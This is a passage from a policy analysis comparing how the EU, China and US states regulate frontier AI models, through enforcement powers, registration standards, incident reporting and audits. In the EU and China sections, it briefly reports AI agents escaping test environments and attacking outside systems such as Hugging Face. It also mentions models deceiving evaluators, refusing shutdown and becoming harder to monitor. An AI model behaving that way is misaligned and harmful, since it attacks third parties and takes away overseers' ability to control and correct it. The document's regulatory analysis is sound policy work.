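The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This extra time has a limited effect on frontier risks because the most capable models on the market in late 2026 are too new to qualify for it.

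The AI Office, acting for the European Commission, can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

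To evaluate a model, officials can ask for its weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. They may also make the company switch off logging of their activity, so that it cannot see how they test the model. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, after checking their financial and professional ties to AI companies.

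In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. SB 53's penalty section gives California's Attorney General no similar power. An EU order could limit the harm from a reckless release in Europe, whereas a fine comes only afterwards. But the order would do little once people had downloaded the model's weights.

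The Commission can also fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The company first gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The AI Office needs skilled people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. They can draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office has also opened a secure channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations. Even so, it mostly has to start from what companies tell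 it. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them. The signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

### The enforcement record so far

The AI Office used its powers for the first time in late August 2026, when it sent companies formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered the security of models, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries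 of their training data.

The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model that fails to comply with a request for information under Article 91 of the Act or gives a misleading answer. The letters' title, "Simple request for information", could suggest that companies were free to ignore them. The Act does allow voluntary requests for some AI systems, but the power to question providers of general-purpose models comes from Article 91.

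The Commission did not name the recipients at first. According to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in an interview on 9 October that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the two American companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient.

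Both companies answered, and on 6 November the Office sent them more questions, this time about incidents in which their models had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) gives Virkkunen's explanation that the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. According to Uuk, the Office wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

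This suggests that a duty to report incidents is useful but cannot be a government's only source of information. A company cannot report an escape it has not noticed, and it may not recognise a minor one as serious. The power to ask follow-up questions partly makes up for this. The EU can ask them without waiting for California to investigate, and OpenAI and Anthropic risk a fine if they give misleading answers.

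Virkkunen described information requests as the usual first step and said that the Commission could still open investigations, although several news outlets have called the Office's inquiries an investigation. By late November the Commission did not appear to have opened formal proceedings or fined anyone. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so a company can infer little from this about what would happen if it seriously broke the rules.

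### Models that are not on the European market

The EU's power over foreign developers depends on their bringing models to its market, but much of what the Code requires happens earlier. Signatories must run lighter tests at set points throughout development, secure their models, and complete a full risk assessment before release. If a company releases a model in Europe, the AI Office can ask what it did before the release.

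The Act is less clear about models that a company has not released. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company may also use a powerful model in-house for a long time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model poses systemic risk. It remains doubtful whether this rule would cover a model that OpenAI used only in its San Francisco offices.

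Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to the summer's incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

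The Act's exclusion for research and development supports the lawyers' reading. The Commission can argue that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and that a model attacking other companies' computers is no longer just the subject of an experiment. Only the Court of Justice can settle which reading is right, but the dispute would matter less if the agents ran on a model already on sale in Europe, because the Act would cover that model anyway.

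Even if the Court agreed with the Commission, the rules would start to apply only once the model had escaped, according to the official. The AI Office could punish a company for what followed, but may not be able to make it build a stronger test environment beforehand.

A company can also release a model elsewhere and keep it out of Europe. The company in the earlier example expected to gain $167 million from an early release. Suppose a fifth of that would come from European customers. If the company expected the AI Office to object, it could release the model early everywhere else and give up only about $33 million. The Act's fines would not deter it, because it would not have placed the model on the EU market. Europeans would go without the model for a while, and a hacker in another country could still use it against them.

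European enforcement could still improve what a company does elsewhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the safety chapter might shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. Enforcement could also have a more direct effect, because companies can use one framework for both California and the EU, as OpenAI has done. If the AI Office persuaded OpenAI to strengthen that document, SB 53 would require the company to follow the stronger version while it remained in force. That could protect people outside Europe, including from models that OpenAI never released in Europe.

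## China: national standards applied through state approval of services

A Chinese developer that wants to offer a chatbot to the public at home must register it with the government, and officials can require it to meet a detailed national standard before they accept it. The developer cannot avoid this requirement without giving up its home market, whereas an American developer can avoid the EU's AI Act by staying out of Europe. The state writes the Chinese standard, while a company in California writes its own test. But the Chinese standard mostly covers political content, discrimination and personal data, and has little to do with the catastrophic risks that the American and European rules address.

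### From industry pledges to laws

Chinese documents on AI safety range from promises that nobody can enforce to national laws.

| Instrument | Issuer | Example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry pledge | Companies, through an industry alliance | AI Safety Commitments of December 2024 | None |
| Guidance | TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | None |
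| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services | None by itself, but regulators can use it to apply binding rules |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | Binding |
| Ministry regulation | Cyberspace Administration of China, often with other ministries | Interim Measures on generative AI services, 2023 | Binding |
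| Law | National legislature | Cybersecurity Law | Binding |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is involved in most of these. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC oversees TC260 and registers generative AI services, so it guides the drafting of a standard and later applies it.

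The rules on companion chatbots, which imitate a human friend or partner, show how a regulation and a standard can develop together. According to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), a report from a European standards project in China, the CAC published draft rules in December 2025 and final ones in April 2026. TC260 is writing a mandatory standard to go with them, which its drafters expect to be ready for publication in April 2027, so companies will have to wait about a year after the final rules for the full technical requirements.

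National legislation has moved more slowly. China dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda and chose pilots, standards and targeted rules instead, according to China Briefing (2026), a business publication. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported on AI laws drafted by experts, but these drafts have no legal force.

The legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in an amendment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* treats this mainly as a policy signal, because the amendment creates no new binding obligations for AI developers and does not directly address risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. But the amended law raises penalties for existing offences involving data and prohibited content.

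### How a recommended standard comes to bind

GB stands for the Chinese term for "national standard", and T means the standard is recommended. Departing from a GB/T standard is not in itself illegal, but regulators often use these standards as the technical benchmark for judging whether a company complies with binding rules, according to China Briefing. Those rules include the 2023 measures on generative AI.

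A start-up whose new chatbot could influence public opinion has to register the service. The 2023 measures are general, so the officials handling the application need more specific criteria for telling a safe chatbot from an unsafe one. GB/T 45654-2025 provides them, and its introduction lists registration among its purposes. If the standard sets a threshold of 90% acceptable answers to test questions and the chatbot scores 85%, the officials can cite the shortfall as a reason to withhold registration.

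The start-up could argue that the standard is only recommended, but it would be arguing with the officials whose approval it needs, and it could not launch in the meantime. By contrast, a company that departs from the European Code of Practice can put its model on sale and defend its methods later.

Registration is now routine. The number of registered systems grew from 302 at the end of 2024 to more than 700 a year later, and the CAC added another 48 in March 2026. Intermediaries reportedly charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle the filing and assessment of one generative AI service. At those prices, most applicants are probably buying help with paperwork and standard tests, because a long investigation by specialists in weapons or hacking would cost far more.

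### What GB/T 45654-2025 requires

The standard is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, has translated. It applies to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public, whether through an app or an interface for other software. One appendix lists 31 risks in five groups, and another gives the minimum number of test questions a company should have for each.

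| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 140 |
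| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three quarters of them on the first two groups. The full collection must have at least 2,000, so a company can choose the topics of the other 870 or more. The company should update the collection at least once a month.

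The requirements start with the training data. The company must check a random sample from each source, such as a website, before collecting from it, and avoid the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must check again after collection and filter all the data before training. To assess the filtering, an evaluator inspects by hand at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, 98% must be acceptable.

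The company tests the finished model in two ways. First, an evaluator draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the collection, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. Second, the evaluator checks whether the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all.

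Average scores can hide a complete failure on one risk. Suppose a company has 2,000 test questions, and only the required minimum of 50 are about terrorism and extremism. A random draw of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 dangerously and everything else well would pass with 97.5%. The refusal test might not catch the failure either. If 20 of the 500 questions that the model should refuse are about terrorism, a draw of 300 would contain about 12, and a model that answered those and refused the rest would score 96%. This matters more for weapons, where a single good set of instructions could be enough to cause serious harm, than for mildly offensive content, where each bad answer does limited harm.

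The main text of the standard sets the 90% pass rate. An appendix marked "for reference" gives the sample sizes and the 95% and 5% limits on refusals, which may leave officials more room to accept other methods.

The company normally does the first check itself. The standard is also a reference for regulators and for third-party evaluators, who can inspect the company's records, interview staff and run the tests. Li Yangchun, an official at a state cyberspace research institute, described a similar combination of self-assessment, outside verification and regulatory spot checks in a state media report, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that compliance testing still had gaps and that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength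 of safety guardrails. GB/T 45654-2025 already had requirements on all three when he spoke, so a company could apparently have registered a service without thoroughly testing some of them.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

None of the 31 risks mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, AI-assisted hacking or loss of control over a model. An evaluator could probably count instructions for making a nerve agent as a danger to national security or to people's health, but the standard sets no minimum number of questions about such weapons. It also does not require anyone to find out whether the model could help a novice make one.

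The standard's cybersecurity requirements oblige companies to look for vulnerabilities in their code, check models for backdoors, monitor what users type for signs of an attack, and separate the computers they use for training from those that serve the public. These measures protect a model from hackers but would not show whether the model itself could carry out cyberattacks.

In September 2025, five months after the standard, TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which covers all these dangers. The framework warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and recommends removing sensitive material on these weapons from training data. It also recommends that people keep the final say over AI systems, with controls such as circuit breakers for extreme situations. China Daily quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial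 Intelligence Laboratory calling the new emphasis on human control a "major leap".

Framework 2.0 is more specific than a declaration of principles. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, including rolling back to an earlier version of a model. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) describes the framework's five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, which depend on how capable a system is and where and how widely people use it.

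Both Geopolitechs and Sheehan and Singer stress that the framework is not binding, so a company can ignore it without penalty. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk management framework of the American standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulations much faster. They note that after the first framework appeared in 2024, TC260 published a plan for AI safety standards four months later, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect within about a year.

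That forecast has been more accurate for some risks than for others. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on risk levels, and it published a draft the following July. No binding standard on AI help with weapons appears to have followed. Sheehan and Singer also observe that control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, and labelling is closer to that concern than biological weapons are.

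TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and could develop beyond human prediction and control. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a Korean commentary, an appendix on managing the risks of agents would have companies give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, ask a person to approve high-risk actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it. The commentary adds that the framework discusses real cases in which models deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down. But version 3.0 is also guidance, so these passages have no more legal force than the ones on weapons in version 2.0.

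### The standards in preparation

In March 2026 TC260 set up WG9, a working group to develop AI safety standards. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. By April it had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens, according to SESEC. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that at the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising one another's evaluation results.

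On 12 and 13 May the group met again in Shanghai. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The six priorities that TC260 had published in April indicate what it wants first:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications;
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is;
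- companion chatbots;
- the safety of agents;
- safety guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

None of these is the management of catastrophic risk from frontier models, which is the main subject of Western companies' frameworks. At least one of the 16 proposals may deal with it, and the work on agents certainly overlaps with it.

The agent standard could matter most, because the CAC wants it to be mandatory. China Mobile is leading the drafting. The standard would apply from design to maintenance and cover agents that use software tools to carry out tasks for users, on devices or in the cloud. Developers would have to let humans intervene in high-risk operations, keep logs, block abnormal behaviour and include an emergency shutdown. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, said it would be the first mandatory standard of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India's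 *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

Critics inside the standards process object that nobody has clearly defined "agent", that the technology is immature, and that binding rules could hold back innovation. The first objection is serious for a mandatory standard, because a company needs to know whether the standard covers its product. Without a clear definition, an official could decide that case by case.

In May, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a separate report that proposes eight standards for agents, six of them for the next one or two years. Concordia AI finds that the report focuses on near-term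 problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though its measures to limit an agent's autonomy suggest some concern about loss of control.

TC260 published its draft on application risk levels on 15 July 2026. A developer would first classify an application by where people use it, what task it performs and how capable it is, then grade its risks on a five-level scale by how likely harm is and how bad it could be. The most severe grade would set the overall level, so an application with a low risk of spreading bad information but a major risk of physical accidents would count as a major risk.

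The draft has few consequences by itself, but regulators could later demand stricter assessments or even licences for applications at the higher levels. Because it grades applications, it is poorly suited to a powerful model that its developer has not yet built into an application. It may also not be finished for some time. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027, though this could be an error for 2026, which would make the comment period 60 days.

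TC260 also keeps producing guidance that might later become standards. According to USITO (2026), an American technology trade office, TC260 asked in July 2026 for comments on practice guidelines for AI browsers and for interaction between agents. The comment period was only two weeks.

### Whether the standards codify company promises

California's legislators made compulsory what companies had already promised, but in China the state's text came first. GB/T 45654-2025 is based on a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, ten months before the industry alliance's AI Safety Commitments. The companies that endorsed the commitments were therefore promising some things that the state was already preparing to require.

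The two texts still overlap, as a comparison of the main promises with the standard shows.

| Promise of December 2024 | Closest requirement in GB/T 45654-2025 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming before release | Tests with questions meant to provoke risky answers | Partial: the tests cover content, with no search for dangerous capabilities |
| A safety team with a named leader | A named person for intellectual property, and enough staff to monitor the service | Weak |
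| Openness about what models can and cannot do | Telling users the service's limitations and suitable uses | Close |
| Data security | Checks on sources, filtering, and consent for personal data | Close |
| Infrastructure security | Code audits, backups, and separate computers for training | Partial: no specific rule on the theft of unreleased model weights |
| Safety of open-source releases | Checks on the open-source data and software a company uses | None for the weights it publishes |
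| "Realistic safety risk baselines" | Pass rates for training data and answers | Partial: no baseline for catastrophic risk |

The close matches are in areas where Chinese regulators already had their own rules or concerns. The promises most like those in a Western safety framework, on red-teaming, open-source releases and risk baselines, have a partial counterpart or none. Framework 2.0 covers more of them, but it is non-binding guidance, so it does not give these voluntary pledges legal force.

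Companies may still have influenced what the state requires. The standard's listed drafting organisations include ten of the seventeen signatories or their subsidiaries, among them Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and MiniMax. This gave the companies a chance to push for requirements they could already meet. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a ministry think tank, plays a central part in both AI standard-setting and the corporate commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

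The Chinese standard is therefore codification only in a loose sense. The mandatory standard on agents may partly support Singer's view that the 2024 commitments could foreshadow regulation, but foreign officials cannot assume that a Chinese regulator will enforce those commitments.

### Models used in-house or released as open weights

GB/T 45654-2025 applies to services for the public, so it does not require a company to test a model that it uses only for its own research. If the company later launches a public service with the model, the standard's requirements on training data will apply to work it did months earlier, but too late to prevent an accident during internal testing. California at least requires summaries of the risks from internal use.

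Chinese officials know about this danger. Outlook India reports that on 1 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Wang Lihong of the CAC called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems. The mandatory agent standard could help, because it would cover research and development as well as deployment. It is less clear whether the standard would cover an agent that a laboratory was only testing and did not plan to offer to users.

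Open-weight models are the bigger gap, since many leading Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A developer that only publishes weights may not count as providing a service under the standard. If another company in China builds a public chatbot with those weights, it must register the chatbot, but someone abroad can run the same model without dealing with a Chinese regulator.

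The standard may improve open-weight models indirectly. Its 90% pass rate applies to the model's own output, before any filtering. A developer that also runs a public chatbot therefore has to train some restraint into the model, and that restraint remains in the weights it publishes. But people who download the weights can retrain the model to remove it.

In August 2026, Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.ai, announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, and acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It delayed publishing the weights and restricted the most sensitive functions to vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according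 to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

GB/T 45654-2025 did not require the delay. Framework 2.0 had warned that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones, but its only proposed remedy was to better assess how flaws spread from one model to another, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Z.ai had signed the Seoul promise to withhold unsafe models, and it seems more likely to have held back GLM-5.3 because of that kind of promise, or its own judgement, than to comply with a Chinese standard. China has since introduced new AI export controls, but Concordia AI does not think they will end open-weight releases.

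### Strict rules and uncertain enforcement

There is a good case that state standards bind companies more tightly than frameworks they write themselves. A Chinese company cannot lower the standard's 90% pass rate, whereas an American developer can weaken its own testing commitment the day before it releases a model. The standard is also far more precise than most company frameworks, which leaves less room for dispute when officials enforce it.

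The penalty can be larger too. An American developer that breaks its framework may pay a fine, but it keeps the profit from an early release. If the CAC refuses to register a service, the company loses all the profit it would have made from the Chinese public while it waits. The threat of that loss should deter a company even if the CAC never fines anyone.

According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. The content of the rules is therefore very important, because such companies will probably work hard to pass a test on discrimination but may do little about biological weapons until an official asks.

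Officials may not, however, apply the standard as strictly as it is worded. In a note to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China text, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China. The standard also requires companies to carry out a new safety assessment in-house after an important update, so what officials know about later versions of a registered chatbot may depend on the company's own tests and any spot checks.

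Officials may also have reasons to be lenient. TC260 describes innovation and development as the first priority in Framework 3.0, and the framework proposes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out new systems under supervision with some exemptions from liability. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thinks the government has put frontier safety on its agenda but is undecided about it. Outsiders who cannot see the registration files are unlikely to find out whether officials waived a requirement.

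Both views can be right. Chinese companies probably do what a determined regulator tells them, but foreigners still may not know what the regulator will insist on.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the regulator. Suppose officials in Washington will decide that American developers should hold back models with strong hacking abilities only if they think a particular Chinese company is at least 80% likely to do the same. They think the company is 95% likely to hold back if the CAC insists and 20% likely if it does not. If they think the CAC is equally likely to insist or not, the overall chance is about 58%. Even if the company were certain to comply when the CAC insisted, the chance would rise only to 60%. To reach 80%, the officials would have to be 80% sure that the CAC would insist.

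GB/T 45654-2025 doesn't require companies to hold back a model with hacking abilities, so it can't give other states confidence that they would. A mandatory standard with this requirement would be much better evidence of what the CAC intended to enforce. The rules on companion chatbots went from draft to final text in about four months, so the Chinese government can write binding rules quickly once it has decided what it wants.

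## What outsiders can check

A government that relies on a foreign company's restraint needs a way to find out if the company breaks its commitments. American officials cannot read the files that Chinese developers submit for registration. Chinese officials can read what Californian developers publish, but the developers may redact passages, and their incident reports go to a state office that keeps them confidential.

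### Public and confidential information

The table shows where the main documents go under each law. It includes Illinois because SB 315, the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, closely resembles the California and New York laws but adds an annual audit.

| Law | Anyone can read | Officials receive | Normally stays inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The safety framework and a report with each new model, with redactions | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use, both exempt from public records law | Redacted passages, full internal-use assessments, test records |
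| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A framework and release reports much like California's | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, a registration statement | Full internal-use assessments, test records |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audit from 2028) | The same as in California, plus a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, the redacted audit report | The unredacted audit report |
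| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary of training content, and any framework or system card the company publishes | From signatories, the unredacted framework, a Model Report and incident reports | Test results beyond the samples in the Model Report, unless the AI Office asks for more |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | The standard with its pass marks, and the number of registered services | Registration files, and company records during an inspection | New in-house assessments after an update, and tests of models that serve no public user |

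In China the pass mark is public, but a foreigner cannot see how narrowly a company passed or whether officials overlooked a failure. A foreigner can read exactly what a company promised in California, but has to rely on the company's own account of the results. The European AI Office probably receives the fullest information routinely available about the American developers, but it has no duty to share it with Beijing.

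SB 53 lets a company redact its framework and its release reports where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with another law. According to the text in AGORA, the company must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

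Suppose a company discovers that its new model can break into the control systems of power stations. A Chinese official would want to see the test results and the safeguards, but the company would have a strong legal case for redacting both. It might also redact a sentence showing that it ran fewer tests than it had promised. SB 53 would not allow that, but a foreign reader could not tell that redaction from the others.

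California's public records exemption extends to employees' reports of violations. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Foreign governments are not on that list, so a country at risk would depend on the federal government or the company choosing to warn it.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce one on reports from employees. Both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. If the first incident report gives a count of zero, OpenAI almost certainly did not report the Hugging Face intrusion. A count of three would leave the question open, because the report would not identify the companies that had filed. Illinois does not have to produce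 its first such report until January 2029.

### What a careful reader can learn from the frameworks

Anyone can study the published frameworks, and SaferAI's assessment of twelve of them is a good test of how much outsiders can learn from them. Stelling and colleagues scored each company on 65 criteria, published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, and broke the results down into four areas.

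| Area | Median company | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance. The researchers think this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. Governance also matters most to anyone who has to trust a company from a distance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75% and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each.

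The companies also said little about how they would stop a model that tried to escape their control, and most described research they hoped to do. More generally, they tended to promise to develop safeguards later without naming them, so a reader cannot judge whether the safeguards would be good enough. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own risk management than as tools for outsiders to hold it to account.

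The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and that the scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company that mentions everything briefly could therefore score better than it deserves. Anthropic and OpenAI both published new documents in 2026, so a foreign ministry would have to repeat the scoring on the current texts. It could do that with a few analysts, because the method needs only public documents. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators and also covers other safety practices. Stelling and colleagues describe it as broader but less detailed on frameworks.

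None of these methods can detect the breach in the earlier example, where the company promised four weeks of outside testing and stopped after one. The company's framework would score well. Someone has to look at the company's records to find the breach.

### How an audit will work in Illinois

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the details.

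The company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays for the audit but may not make the payment depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The audit provisions do not require the auditor to hold a licence, so in practice the company is the first to judge whether its auditor is qualified.

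The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking and copying. These rules are reasonable for documents that a spy would want, but an auditor who cannot take good notes will find it harder to prove a point that the company disputes.

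After the review, the auditor writes a report stating whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks. The report must describe and explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and disclose the auditors' names, methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.

In the example, the auditor would compare the promise of four weeks with the testing team's invoices and logs, and would have to report the shortfall if it was material. The auditor could still conclude that the company had substantially complied, so a foreign official should read the list of deviations before the overall conclusion. If the company had changed "four weeks" to "a period we consider appropriate" the day before release, the auditor would have no broken promise to report. The audit tests whether the company followed its framework and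 published what the Act requires, not whether the framework is good.

The audit also doesn't cover the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is in a separate section of the Act. An auditor would still check whether the company followed its own procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, because the framework has to include those procedures. The auditor might discover a hidden incident that way.

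Finally, within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company chooses what to redact, on the same grounds as in California. The Act entitles officials only to the redacted copy, although Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the company as giving them the audit report. DLA Piper finds no explicit right to more than the redacted copy. The Attorney General could presumably demand the full report in an investigation. The Act seems to allow for this, since it exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from the state's freedom of information law.

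If the company released its model in February 2028 and received the auditor's report the following January, the public might not learn about the missing three weeks until February 2029. By then the model would probably be obsolete, and any other country that had held back its own developers would have been at a disadvantage for a year.

The fines do little to make up for the delay. The maximums are the same as New York's, according to DLA Piper, and are far too small to deter a company from a lucrative early release. Even a perfect auditor would therefore deter a company only if it stood to lose customers, staff or political support once the breach was published.

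Publication may well make audit reports less candid. Cooley warns clients that a report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows the pressure on an auditor to write cautiously. A company is not allowed to pay more for a favourable report, but nothing in the audit provisions stops it from hiring a different auditor the next year.

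### Registered auditors in California, licensed ones in Washington

In September 2026, California enacted two laws about who may audit AI companies, but it still does not require the companies to be audited.

The first, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations, auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. By January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending or removing them. No developer has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer that does may pay market rates, but again the payment cannot depend on the result. Each organisation must report every year on its methods, governance and funding, but the law does not require it to report what it found at any company.

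Companies have only a modest legal incentive to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that meets a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. An earlier version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers of certified models much stronger protection, a presumption in court that they had taken reasonable care.

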